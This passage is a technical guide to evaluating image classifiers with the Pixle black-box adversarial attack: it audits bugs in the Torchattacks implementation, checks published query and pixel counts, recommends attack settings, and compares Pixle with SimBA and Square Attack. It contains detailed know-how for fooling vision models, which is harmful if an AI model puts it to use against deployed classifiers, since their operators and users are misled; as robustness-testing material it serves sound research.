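- The similarity rule picks the position whose colour is closest to that of the source pixel without being the same.
- The distance rule picks the position whose colour differs most from the source pixel's.
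- The similarity distribution rule draws a position at random, with higher probabilities for similar colours.
- The distance distribution rule also draws at random, with higher probabilities for very different colours.

Every rule except the random one compares the colour of each source pixel with the whole image, which takes computing time but no queries. The plain similarity and distance rules are deterministic, so their candidates vary only with the choice of patch. With one-pixel patches on a 32 × 32 image, they allow at most 1,024 different candidates from a given starting image, while the random rule allows about a million. The distance rule is also especially prone to collisions, in which several source pixels get the same destination. If a patch lies in a bright sky and one pixel in the image is darker than all the others, every pixel in the patch may be assigned to that dark pixel,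 and a nine-pixel patch then changes only one pixel. Drawing destinations from a distribution avoids both the shortage of candidates and the collisions.

The 2022 paper describes the two distributions only in words. Torchattacks calculates the difference d between two colours as the average of the absolute differences in red, green and blue. It gives each position a score s, which is d for the distance rule and 1/(1 + d) for the similarity rule, except that positions with exactly the source pixel's colour score 0. It then makes each position's probability proportional to e^s.

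On images scaled from 0 to 1, these formulas produce nearly uniform distributions. Under the distance rule, s lies between 0 and 1, so the most different colour is at most e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as an identical one. Under the similarity rule, s ranges from 0.5 for the greatest possible difference to close to 1 for a near-perfect match, so the ratio is at most e⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.65. On a 32 × 32 image, no position ever has more than about a 0.3% chance. The library's two distribution rules are therefore much closer to the random rule than one would expect from their names, and finding little difference between them tells a tester little about whether colour matters. Multiplying s by a constant before taking the exponential would make colour matter more.

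### What the Torchattacks code does

Different implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under the same query limit, and scored each by how close its changes came to the smallest successful ones any attack found. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. The ART version made five random starts instead of one, and used up its queries before it could look for smaller changes. The tests also exposed an indexing error in the Torchattacks version of another attack, DeepFool. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues conclude that testers should audit an implementation before relying on it. AttackBench doesn't cover Pixle, which needs no gradients, but the Torchattacks version of Pixle also shows why an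 audit is needed.

Its defaults differ greatly from the settings in either paper:

| | Pomponi and colleagues (2022) | Pomponi and colleagues (2023) | Torchattacks defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source patch | 3 × 3 pixels | Size 3 on CIFAR-10, 1% of the image elsewhere | Each side 2 to 10 pixels, chosen at random |
| Restarts × candidates | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Restart without an improvement | Keep the current image and continue | End the attack and return the current image | Keep the last candidate if nothing has improved yet, otherwise the best image so far, and continue |

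A default run tries one twenty-fifth as many candidates as the maximum in the 2022 paper, and its patches contain between 4 and 100 pixels, with an average of 36 before cropping at the border. A success rate from the defaults is therefore weak evidence of how well the published attack would perform, and the L0 distances aren't comparable either. To reproduce the 2022 settings, a tester must set both patch dimensions to 3, the restarts to 100 and the iterations to 50.

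The two papers and the library also differ in how they handle a restart in which no candidate improves on the best value. The 2022 algorithm leaves the image unchanged and tries again. The 2023 algorithm stops, so one failed restart of 20 candidates ends the attack even if 99 restarts remain. If nothing has yet improved on the original image, Torchattacks keeps the last candidate of the restart, which is usually worse than the original, and builds the next restart on it. These changes accumulate until a candidate beats the starting probability. After that, the library keeps the best image it has found.

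This looks like an oversight. It lets early candidates add changed pixels that didn't lower the probability, and if the attack never makes progress, the image comes back with several hundred random changes. But it can help when a very confident network gives the true class a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, which happens in 32-bit arithmetic once the true class's raw score is about 17 higher than all the others. Small changes to the image then leave the probability at 1. The 2023 algorithm would stop after the first restart, while the library keeps altering pixels until the probability changes.

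Pomponi and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments on Pixle with Torchattacks. Unless the library's code has changed since then, their results come from an attack that keeps the last candidate, which differs from the algorithm printed in the same paper.

The library also runs the model twice on every candidate, once to get the probability of the true class and once to check the label. One run would be enough, because the probabilities already determine the label. With the initial query, a default attack runs the model up to 1 + 2 × 200 = 401 times, and an attack with the 2022 settings up to 10,001 times. On a local model, the second run only wastes time. An online service would charge for both runs and count both towards its rate limit. If the model's output varies between runs, for example because a defence adds random noise to the input, a candidate's probability and label may not match.

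Setting the option `update_each_iteration` to true selects the Iterative schedule. In that mode, the library accepts only one image at a time. It also ignores the number of restarts and uses only the number of iterations, so it tries ten candidates by default. A tester who changes only this option will find that Iterative does very badly, but it will have tried ten candidates instead of 200.

The random choices come from NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work, so setting PyTorch's random seed alone doesn't make a run repeatable.

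### Swapped rows and columns

The most serious error in the code is that it swaps the row and column of each destination. The library, like PyTorch, stores images with the row before the column, but all the destination rules produce the column first. The step that writes the colours then uses that first number as the row, so a pixel meant for row 4, column 1 lands in row 1, column 4.

For the random rule on a square image, this makes no difference, because the mirror image of a random position is just another random position. (A separate quirk in the rounding means that the random rule never writes to the last row or the last column. On a 32 × 32 image, this protects 63 of the 1,024 pixels.)

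The colour-based rules no longer work as their names suggest. In the picture of the barn, suppose the similarity rule matches a source pixel of grass with the grass in row 4, column 1. The library then overwrites the mirrored position, row 1, column 4, which is sky. The check that stops a pixel from being copied onto itself also tests the wrong position. It rules out the source pixel's mirrored position, which would have been a good destination, and allows the pixel's own position, where a copy changes nothing and wastes part of the candidate.

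As a result, testing the similarity or distance rule in Torchattacks instead tests copying to the mirror image of a similar or different pixel, where the colour has no fixed relation to that of the source. The library's mistake gives no reason to doubt the 2022 comparison of the rules, which ran on different code that Pomponi and colleagues published in their own repository.

Even the random rule fails on images that aren't square. For a photograph 320 pixels wide and 240 high, the library draws a column number between 0 and 318 and then uses it as a row number, but the rows only go up to 239. About a quarter of the destinations don't exist, and a single one stops the program with an indexing error. The smallest default patch, with four pixels, causes this error about two times in three, and a patch of average size almost always does. Tall images fail in the same way because the row numbers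 are too large for the columns.

The problem does not show up on standard benchmarks because their images are square. The infrared photographs in the 2023 paper were also square, since Pomponi and colleagues resized them to 420 pixels on each side. Swapping the two coordinates in the line that writes the colours fixes the problem. A simple check is to use an image with a different colour in every pixel, copy one pixel to a chosen row and column, and see where it ends up. Cropping photographs to squares avoids the crash but leaves the similarity and distance rules wrong.

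### Signs of a faulty run

A very high success rate isn't in itself suspicious. For instance, *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition* (El Khayati et al., 2026) reports 99–100% for Pixle on most of its models. But several common mistakes also raise the rate or distort the other figures, and most leave evidence.

One mistake is to count images that the model misclassified from the start as successes. Torchattacks doesn't check how the model classifies the original image. It makes a candidate, finds that the model's label is wrong, and stops, so the result looks like a quick success with a few changed pixels. A sign of this mistake is a cluster of successes on the first candidate, about as many as the model's ordinary errors. The tester should classify all images before the attack and remove those the model gets wrong.

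Correct published figures can differ for the same reason. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues calculate the success rate over the whole dataset, so it equals the model's ordinary error rate when the attack isn't allowed to change the images. A rate calculated this way has to be converted before it can be compared with Pixle's.

Pixel values in the wrong range are harder to spot with Pixle than with other attacks. Kim (2020), who wrote Torchattacks, specifies that images must be scaled between 0 and 1, and warns that the attacks don't reverse any normalisation, the shifting and rescaling that many networks expect. An attack that adds noise and then clips to that range would visibly damage a normalised image. Pixle only copies values, so it runs without an error on any scale, and under the random rule its results are correct as long as the network receives the values it expects.

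If the tester normalises the images and the model normalises them again, accuracy falls before the attack starts, and the attack then succeeds too easily. The tester should therefore measure accuracy on unaltered images with exactly the same code that the attack uses, and compare it with the model's known accuracy. Pixel scale also affects the distance distribution rule. A rule that is nearly uniform on a smaller scale becomes nearly deterministic on values from 0 to 255, because the exponential makes the most different colours overwhelmingly likely to be chosen.

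A related mistake is to give Torchattacks a model that already returns probabilities. The library expects raw scores and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. Applying softmax a second time leaves the top class the same, so success is still detected correctly, but it compresses the probabilities. A probability of 1 becomes e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.23 with ten classes and less than 0.003 with 1,000. A starting probability that never exceeds 0.23 on CIFAR-10 is a clear sign of this error.

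Query counts are often too low. A tester who counts passes through the candidate loop will report 200 for a full default run, when the model ran 401 times. Cinà and colleagues avoid this by putting the model in a wrapper that counts every call and stops the attack at the query limit. The wrapper also records the best adversarial example found, since many implementations return the last one they tried. The same wrapper would work for Pixle. It is unclear from the 2023 paper whether its query figures include the library's second run on each candidate, so they could differ by a factor of two from a count of distinct images.

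Finally, L0 is easy to overstate. A copied pixel usually differs from the one it replaces in all three channels, so counting colour values instead of pixels nearly triples the result. Adding up the patch sizes of all accepted candidates also overstates L0, because some copies land on pixels that had already changed or had the same colour.

Testers can check the reported L0 against the patch size. If an attack with 3 × 3 patches succeeds during its first restart, it can't have changed more than nine pixels, so an L0 of 27 means that the count was per channel. An L0 close to the total number of pixels usually means that the tester normalised the image and converted it back before comparing, which left tiny rounding errors in untouched pixels. Pixle copies values exactly, so a comparison made before any such conversion needs no tolerance for rounding.

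## Choosing the settings and estimating the number of queries

Before running Pixle, a tester has to choose the patch size, the number of candidates per restart, the number of restarts and the destination rule. The 2022 paper includes experiments on most of these settings. Together, the settings determine how many queries the attack uses for each pixel it changes, so a reader can check the published figures against them. Most are consistent with the stated settings, but a few can't have come from them.

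### Patch size

Pomponi and colleagues tried square patches of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 pixels, using random destinations and up to 100 restarts of 50 candidates. They attacked two common types of convolutional network, ResNet and VGG. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, all three sizes succeeded on every image. On average, 1×1 patches took 314 queries and changed 6.9 pixels, 3×3 patches took 119 queries and changed 26.8 pixels, and 5×5 patches took 78 queries and changed 51.6 pixels.

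Moving patches of nine pixels instead of single pixels cut the queries by 62%, but going from nine to 25 cut them by only another 34% and nearly doubled the number of changed pixels. According to Pomponi and colleagues, larger patches change more pixels than they need to because the attack stops at the first misclassified image and never checks whether some of the copied pixels were unnecessary.

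On ImageNet, small patches also lower the success rate. With one-pixel patches, the attack succeeded on 94.5% of images against a ResNet50, with an average of 1,417 queries and 28.9 changed pixels. A hundred restarts can then change at most 100 of the 50,176 pixels, so some attacks probably failed because they ran out of restarts.

On CIFAR-10, the success rate is little help in choosing the best settings. In their 2023 paper, Pomponi and colleagues varied Pixle's patch size on another CIFAR-10 ResNet and got a 100% success rate every time. The settings differed only in the number of queries and the number of pixels changed.

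### About 50 queries per changed pixel

With one-pixel patches, each restart changes at most one more pixel, and every restart except the last tries all 50 of its candidates. An attack that succeeds in its seventh restart has therefore tried between 301 and 350 candidates and changed at most seven pixels. For any classifier, the attack uses about 50 queries per changed pixel. Attacking a more robust classifier takes more restarts, but the tester chooses how many candidates to allow in each one.

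If every restart finds an improvement, and the successful candidate comes on average halfway through the last restart, the number of changed pixels should be about q/50 + 0.5, where q is the number of queries. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet this gives 6.8 pixels, and the paper reports 6.9. For the ImageNet ResNet50 it gives 28.8, and the paper reports 28.9. The number of queries in a one-pixel run therefore nearly determines the number of changed pixels in that run, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence of robustness.

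For larger patches there is a strict upper limit. An attack with q queries has begun at most q/50 + 1 restarts, and each restart changes at most s² pixels if the patch has side s:

changed pixels ≤ s² × (q/50 + 1)

The limit also holds for averages over many images, because it is linear in q. Applied to the published patch-size results, it gives:

| Dataset and network | Side | Success | Queries | Pixels changed | Upper limit |
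|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 1 | 100% | 314 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| | 3 | 100% | 119 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| | 5 | 100% | 78 | 51.6 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 1 | 99.1% | 343 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| | 3 | 100% | 80 | 20.1 | 23.4 |
| | 5 | 100% | 56 | 38.2 | 53.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 1 | 96.8% | 754 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| | 3 | 99.6% | 310 | 59.0 | 64.8 |
| | 5 | 99.8% | 182 | 98.0 | 116.0 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 1 | 99.6% | 242 | 18.0 | 5.8 (exceeded) |
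| | 3 | 100% | 87 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| | 5 | 100% | 52 | 43.2 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 1 | 94.5% | 1,417 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| | 3 | 98.0% | 341 | 155.7 | 70.4 (exceeded) |
| | 5 | 99.5% | 223 | 286.2 | 136.7 (exceeded) |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 1 | 95.6% | 1,194 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| | 3 | 99.0% | 519 | 98.5 | 102.4 |
| | 5 | 99.5% | 339 | 183.9 | 194.5 |

Fifteen of the 18 rows pass, most of them just below the limit, which is good evidence that those experiments ran as described.

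The two ImageNet ResNet50 rows that fail look like real measurements made with a different setting. Swapping pixels instead of copying them would double the limits to about 141 and 273, still below the reported 155.7 and 286.2. With 20 candidates per restart, the expected numbers of changed pixels are 158 and 292, close to the reported values. Pomponi and colleagues used 20 candidates in their 2023 paper, so they may have done the same for these rows.

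If so, the drop from 1,417 to 341 queries overstates the effect of patch size, because the number of candidates changed as well. The drop from 1,194 to 519 on VGG16 is a better guide. The row with 341 queries is also the paper's main ImageNet result for ResNet50. Anyone who repeats it with the stated settings will probably need more queries and change fewer pixels.

The TinyImageNet figures are harder to reconcile. With 20 candidates per restart, 242 queries could change at most 13.1 pixels, but the paper reports 18.0. Counting colour values instead of pixels raises the maximum only to 17.5 with the stated schedule. The standard deviation of the queries is also less than six times that of the changed pixels, compared with about 50 times in the other one-pixel rows. At least one of the figures is probably a misprint, so it's safest to ignore the row's query and pixel counts.

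One remark in the paper's text also conflicts with its table. Citing a graph for VGG11, the paper reports that 80% of CIFAR-10 images are broken after 600 queries. If the other fifth had needed more than 600, the average would be at least 120 queries, but the table gives 80.

Pomponi and colleagues' code repository includes the configuration files for the experiments, so anyone trying to reproduce the doubtful rows should start there.

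### Keeping every improvement or only the best

Pomponi and colleagues compared the two schedules on the CIFAR-10 VGG11, with one-pixel patches and random destinations. Iterative keeps each improvement immediately, while Restart-Iterative keeps only the best candidate of each restart.

The paper is inconsistent about how many candidates each restart had. A caption gives 59, while the text mentions 100 iterations and 50 restarts. With 59 candidates, the reported 170 queries for 50 restarts could have changed at most 3.9 pixels, but the paper reports 8.9. All four Restart-Iterative results fit about 20 candidates. On that assumption, the two schedules can be compared at equal limits:

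| Maximum candidates | Schedule | Success | Queries | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Restart-Iterative | 95.5% | 170 | 8.9 |
| | Iterative | 92.4% | 131 | 20.4 |
| 2,000 | Restart-Iterative | 98.2% | 199 | 10.2 |
| | Iterative | 93.1% | 206 | 21.1 |
| 10,000 | Restart-Iterative | 100% | 209 | 10.9 |
| | Iterative | 94.3% | 697 | 21.9 |

Pomponi and colleagues' conclusion that Restart-Iterative is better on every measure holds at the two higher limits, but at 1,000 candidates Iterative used fewer queries. Iterative succeeds quickly on easy images but stalls on harder ones. At the highest limit, it failed on 5.7% of images and used all 10,000 queries on each, which accounts for about 570 of its average of 697 queries. Averages like this therefore depend heavily on the limit the tester sets.

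Iterative stalls because it accepts improvements of any size. With a limit of 50 candidates, it changed 12.2 pixels in 31 queries, so it kept about two candidates in five. Each small gain uses up a pixel and changes which further copies would help, and the attack has no deliberate way to undo a change. On some images, it reaches a point where the true class still has the highest probability but almost no single copy lowers that probability further. Restart-Iterative can get stuck this way because it never accepts a worse image either. But it takes fewer, larger steps and usually causes a misclassification before it runs out of improvements.

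A second reason may be that Restart-Iterative could get past very confident predictions in a way that Iterative can't. This would be the case if the code behind the 2022 results kept the last candidate of an early failed restart, as Torchattacks does.

(The paper also gives Iterative a success rate of 6.1% with a limit of 50 candidates. That can't be right, because if 93.9% of the attacks had used all 50, the average would be at least 47 queries, and the paper reports 31. A rate of about 61% would fit.)

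The schedule experiment and the patch-size experiment both include one-pixel attacks on VGG11 with 100 restarts, but they use different numbers of candidates per restart, so comparing them shows the effect of that setting. With about 20 candidates, the attack took 199 queries and changed 10.2 pixels. With 50, it took 343 queries and changed 7.3 pixels. Searching longer before each change therefore took 144 more queries and changed about three fewer pixels.

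### Destination rules

The same VGG11 served for a comparison of the four rules that use colour:

| Rule | Success | Queries | Pixels changed | Queries per changed pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 17.6% | 8,297 | 40.1 | 207 |
| Similarity | 96.5% | 1,029 | 10.0 | 103 |
| Distance distribution | 99.3% | 536 | 5.9 | 91 |
| Similarity distribution | 99.1% | 605 | 3.1 | 195 |

The average of 8,297 queries is above the 5,000-query limit in the main experiments. A limit of 10,000 would fit this average well, since the 82.4% of attacks that failed would contribute 8,240 queries to it.

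The distance rule fails because at any moment only a few extreme pixels, such as the very darkest and brightest, can be destinations. The attack therefore works through the image in order of colour, and the classifier may not depend on those positions. It still changed 40 pixels on average, so it kept finding improvements, but they were too small to matter. Drawing the destination at random, as the two distribution rules do, lets the attack reach the rest of the image. Pomponi and colleagues likewise credit this randomness with helping the search avoid local minima.

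The similarity rule surprisingly fooled a network on 96.5% of images with only ten copied pixels. Most pixels in a photograph have nearly the same colour as some other pixel in it, so copying a colour onto its closest match should hardly change the image. The matches may have been looser than the description suggests, or the code may have written the colours to the wrong positions, as Torchattacks does. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence about the effect of similar colours.

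The difference between 5.9 and 3.1 changed pixels for the two distribution rules may not be due to colour either. Two of the four rules used about 100 queries per changed pixel and the other two about 200, which suggests that they didn't all use the same number of candidates per restart. More candidates per restart would alone reduce the number of changed pixels.

The comparison also leaves out the random rule, so these results do not show that a colour-based rule does better than random destinations. In the patch-size experiment, random one-pixel copies succeeded on 99.1% of images for the same network, with 343 queries and half the limit.

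### Why blind search works at all

Pixle chooses its changes without information about which pixels matter, yet often succeeds within a few hundred queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains this by treating a sparse attack as a local search, with one rule for proposing changes and another for accepting them.

In its simplified model, an image has N pixels, of which γ are helpful to the attacker. The attack always keeps exactly k pixels changed and succeeds once r of them are helpful. The model assumes that every helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, regardless of the other pixels, and that the rest have no effect.

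In each step, the attack restores one random changed pixel and changes a random new one instead. Suppose j of the k changed pixels are already helpful. The step lowers the margin only if the attack gives up an unhelpful pixel, which has probability (k − j)/k, and picks up a helpful one, which has probability (γ − j)/(N − k). The average wait for an improvement is 1 divided by the product of these probabilities. If the attack starts with no helpful pixels and keeps only improvements, the waits add up to

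expected steps = Σ k(N − k) / [(k − j)(γ − j)], summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1

The earlier example had 1,024 pixels, of which 20 were changed and 50 were helpful, and the attack needed 10 of the helpful ones. Finding the first helpful pixel takes 20 × 1,004 / (20 × 50) ≈ 20 steps. Finding the tenth takes 20 × 1,004 / (11 × 41) ≈ 45 steps, because fewer helpful pixels remain and fewer of the changed ones are worth giving up. The whole search takes about 300 steps.

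If the attack accepts every step, the 20 changed pixels are just a random set at any moment. The probability that at least ten are helpful is at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten pixels out of 20. That is one success in about 70 million steps. Keeping only improvements lets the attack find the ten helpful pixels one after another, rather than having to hit on all ten at once.

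The assumption that effects add is a good approximation for small changes. On 17 networks, the effect of exchanging two pixels (restoring one and changing the other) had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the sum of the two separate effects. This doesn't test whether the effects of ten or twenty changes still add up, or whether all helpful pixels help equally.

The model describes attacks with a fixed number of changed pixels, such as the one that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, introduced. Pixle starts with no changed pixels and adds more as it goes. If it adds one pixel at a time and keeps each improvement, as in the Iterative schedule, the expected number of steps in the same example is

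1,024 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/41) ≈ 226

This is lower than 300 because the attack never has to restore one pixel in order to change another. On real networks the difference may be much larger. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* estimates that on a standard CIFAR-10 network, only about one random exchange in 500 would lower the margin on images that had so far resisted the attack. Restoring a pixel that the attack has already chosen usually raises the margin more than changing a random new one lowers it. Pixle avoids that increase, but the number of pixels it changes keeps growing.

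Pixle's results also show that the assumption of equal effects is wrong. In the example, about one random change in 20 helps at the start, but Iterative kept about two in five on VGG11. Evidently, many changes help a little and a few help a lot. If they all helped equally, Restart-Iterative with 50 candidates per restart would need more than 500 queries in the example instead of 226, and would still change ten pixels. On the real network, it changed far fewer pixels than Iterative, because the best of many candidates is much better than the first one that helps.

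The formula is also unsuitable for predicting Pixle's query count because whether a copy helps depends on the colour as well as the position, and a larger patch moves helpful and harmful pixels together. A tester doesn't know γ or r for a real network anyway, so a small trial is a better way to estimate the count.

### Settings for few queries or few changed pixels

If queries are scarce, larger patches are the best choice. Attacks with patches three to five pixels on a side succeeded on nearly all CIFAR-10 images, using at most about 120 queries on average. Testing fewer candidates per restart should save additional queries, because every restart that doesn't succeed tests all of its candidates even if the first was good enough to keep. Ten or 20 candidates per restart is a reasonable starting point. One-pixel Iterative is also fast, but too many of its attacks stall for it to serve as the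 only test of a classifier.

To change the image as little as possible, the tester should use one-pixel patches with 50 or more candidates per restart. The tester should also allow enough restarts. On VGG11, raising the limit from 100 to 500 increased the success rate from 98.2% to 100% and the average number of queries by only ten, because most attacks finished long before reaching the limit.

Pixle has no setting for the maximum number of changed pixels, but a tester can cap it by limiting the number of restarts. To stay within 50 pixels, a tester can allow 50 restarts with one-pixel patches or five restarts with three-by-three patches. If there is also a query limit, dividing it by the number of candidates per restart gives the maximum number of restarts. A limit of 1,000 queries allows 20 restarts of 50 candidates, so one-pixel patches could change at most 20 pixels. Attacks on the ImageNet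 VGG16 needed to change 24.4 pixels on average, so many of them would fail under that cap. With 20 candidates per restart, the same query limit allows 50 restarts and therefore up to 50 changed pixels.

To estimate the number of queries needed for a new classifier, a tester can attack about 100 images and record how many restarts each one takes. An attack that takes m restarts of T candidates needs about T × (m − ½) queries. If the median is 12 restarts of 50 candidates, the median attack needs about 575 queries. The median is more informative than the average because a few hard images need far more queries than the rest. On the ImageNet VGG16 with a patch side of three, the standard deviation was 780 queries and the average was 519. Torchattacks runs the model twice per candidate, so the estimate must be doubled if the service charges for every run.

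After an attack with large patches succeeds, it can restore the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with a patch side of three, this would take about 27 more queries, for a total of about 146, less than half of what one-pixel patches needed. Neither Pixle paper tests this, so it's unclear how many pixels could be restored.

Patch sizes in Torchattacks are easy to get wrong because the library treats a whole number as a length in pixels and a decimal as a fraction of the image's side. A setting of 1 gives a side of one pixel, while 1.0 gives a side as long as the image. On a 224 × 224 image, setting both dimensions to 0.01 gives a patch of 2 × 2 pixels, not 1% of the image's pixels, which would be about 500. Setting both to 0.1 gives a patch of roughly that size. The defaults are also a poor choice for keeping changes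 small, because they can overwrite more than 400 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image if every restart keeps a candidate.

A success rate is hard to interpret without these settings. El Khayati and colleagues report that Pixle succeeded on at least 99.5% of images for three networks that read handwritten Arabic characters, but on only 11.4% for a fourth, SqueezeNet, on the same dataset. They don't give the patch size, the number of restarts or the number of queries. The attack could have reached the high rates by overwriting much of each image. The low rate could mean that SqueezeNet resists rearrangement or that the search stopped too early.

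## Running additive black-box attacks for comparison

A success rate for Pixle is hard to interpret without another attack to compare it with. If dense noise fools the classifier on the same images with the same number of queries, the classifier is fragile in general, and its failures may have little to do with rearrangement. If only one of the two attacks succeeds, the difference comes from the classifier or from how the two attacks search. The attacks below either add faint noise to the whole image or repaint a few pixels, and none of them needs the target's gradient. Most use the classifier's scores, and those that use only its predicted label come last.

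### Estimating a gradient from queries

The oldest approach is to copy a white-box attack and replace the exact gradient with an estimate. Measuring the slope for one colour value at a time is too expensive for photographs, so attackers measure it along random directions. Croce and colleagues use a common version that takes two queries per direction:

1. Draw a random direction s, with one normally distributed number for each colour value.
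2. Query the model at x + ηs and at x − ηs, where η is a small step.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first and divide by 2η, which gives the slope along s.
4. Multiply s by this slope to get the estimated gradient.

This example uses the four-pixel classifier from earlier, with the image (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and the weights (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1), which are also its true gradient. The random direction is s = (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5), and η is 0.1.

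| Query | Image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x + ηs | (1.0, 0.7, 0.25, 0.05) | 1.175 |
| x − ηs | (0.8, 0.9, 0.15, 0.15) | 1.025 |

The slope is (1.175 − 1.025) / 0.2 = 0.75, so the estimated gradient is (0.75, −0.75, 0.375, −0.375). The signs are right for the first and last pixels and wrong for the middle two. Noise of size ε based on these signs lowers the score by ε, compared with 3ε if all four signs were right. More pairs of queries improve the estimate because the errors average out.

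The attacker then moves the image slightly against the estimated gradient, brings it back within the distance limit, and repeats. The attack usually has no acceptance rule, so it keeps the bad steps that bad estimates produce. Using more queries for each estimate doesn't necessarily help. When Croce and colleagues tried this for an untargeted sparse attack, the success rate stayed about the same and the attack used more queries.

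This method is poorly suited to sparse changes because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and repainting a pixel is a large change. Croce and colleagues ran PGD₀, a white-box attack that limits the number of changed pixels, with estimated gradients. With a limit of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 38.0% of images against an ImageNet ResNet-50. Targeted attacks with a limit of 150 pixels succeeded on only 1.4% after 100,000 queries.

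### SimBA

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which draws a direction from a fixed set, without replacement, and adds a small multiple of it to the image. If the probability of the true class falls, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that doesn't lower the probability either, it discards the direction. This takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average. Like Pixle, an untargeted SimBA attack needs only the top label and its probability.

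The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so steps never cancel or reinforce each other. After T accepted steps of size ε, the L2 distance from the original image is ε√T before any clipping of pixel values. With the usual step size of 0.2, 100 accepted steps give a distance of 2, and 625 give 5.

The simplest set of directions changes one colour channel of one pixel at a time. SimBA-DCT uses smooth, low-frequency waves that spread across the whole image. Guo and colleagues found that either adding or subtracting the wave lowered the true class's probability for 98% of these waves, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries with single pixels and 582 with waves. The median targeted attack took 7,038 with single pixels and 4,854 with waves. But in the targeted test, waves failed on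 about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while single pixels succeeded on every image.

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tested SimBA with a fixed set of directions, the main ones found in a surrogate's gradients. These clearly outperformed single pixels but did only about as well as the waves, which were sometimes slightly better. A tester who runs SimBA should therefore start with the wave version, which doesn't need a second model.

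### Square Attack

SimBA can't undo an accepted step, and each step is small. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) addressed both weaknesses with a random search that immediately uses almost the whole permitted distance and can overwrite any earlier change.

The L-infinity version begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image. In each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by the full limit ε. The attack then repeats these steps:

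1. Look up the current side length in a schedule.
2. Place a square of that size at a random position.
3. Choose a random sign for each colour channel, and set the noise in that channel to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
4. Clip pixel values to the valid range and query the model.
5. Keep the square if the margin between the true class and its strongest competitor falls, and discard it otherwise.

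The search can therefore replace a badly chosen square with a better one in the same place. Computing the margin requires the two highest scores, while Pixle needs only one score.

In the usual setting for ImageNet, the first squares cover 5% of the image. The attack halves that area at fixed points in the run, so that early squares make large changes and later ones refine them. For a 224 × 224 image and a limit of 10,000 queries, the side lengths are:

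| From iteration | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side in pixels | 50 | 35 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The schedule of square sizes scales with the query limit. After 800 queries, a run planned for 1,000 is using squares three pixels wide, while a run planned for 10,000 is still using squares 18 pixels wide. A tester who wants the success rate at 1,000 queries should therefore start a new run with that limit, because a longer run probably understates the success rate at that point.

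To stay within an L2 limit, the attack picks two square windows, removes the noise from one, and uses the freed L2 distance to strengthen the noise in the other.

Square changes work well against convolutional networks because the first layer of these networks processes the image through small square windows. For a given number of changed pixels, a compact square completely fills the most windows. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and a limit of 0.05. Squares took 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when the same number of pixels were changed at scattered positions and everything else was kept the same. Pixle scatters the pixels of its patches, so it may need extra queries for the same reason.

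Square Attack quickly became the standard comparison for dense score-based attacks. These older results are for untargeted attacks on the same ResNet-50, with at most 10,000 queries. Bandits is a gradient-estimation attack that reuses information from earlier steps.

| Attack | Limit | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | L-infinity 0.05 | 98.6% | 727 | 136 |
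| Square Attack | L-infinity 0.05 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| Bandits | L2 5 | 93.2% | 939 | 392 |
| SimBA-DCT | L2 5 | 87.3% | 582 | 467 |
| Square Attack | L2 5 | 99.3% | 616 | 170 |

Under the L2 limit, SimBA-DCT has a lower average query count than Square Attack only because the averages leave out failures. Square Attack broke many difficult images on which SimBA-DCT failed, and these raised Square Attack's average. On the images that all three L2 attacks broke, Square Attack needed 287 queries and SimBA-DCT needed 563.

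Square Attack can also outperform attacks that use the exact gradient, because some networks respond so unevenly to small changes that the gradient doesn't point in a useful direction. On one hardened classifier of handwritten digits, with an L2 limit of 2.5, a gradient attack with 100 random starts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### Superpixel Attack

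Square Attack perturbs square regions regardless of what the picture shows. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squares with superpixels, compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A patch of sky might be one superpixel and part of a roof another.

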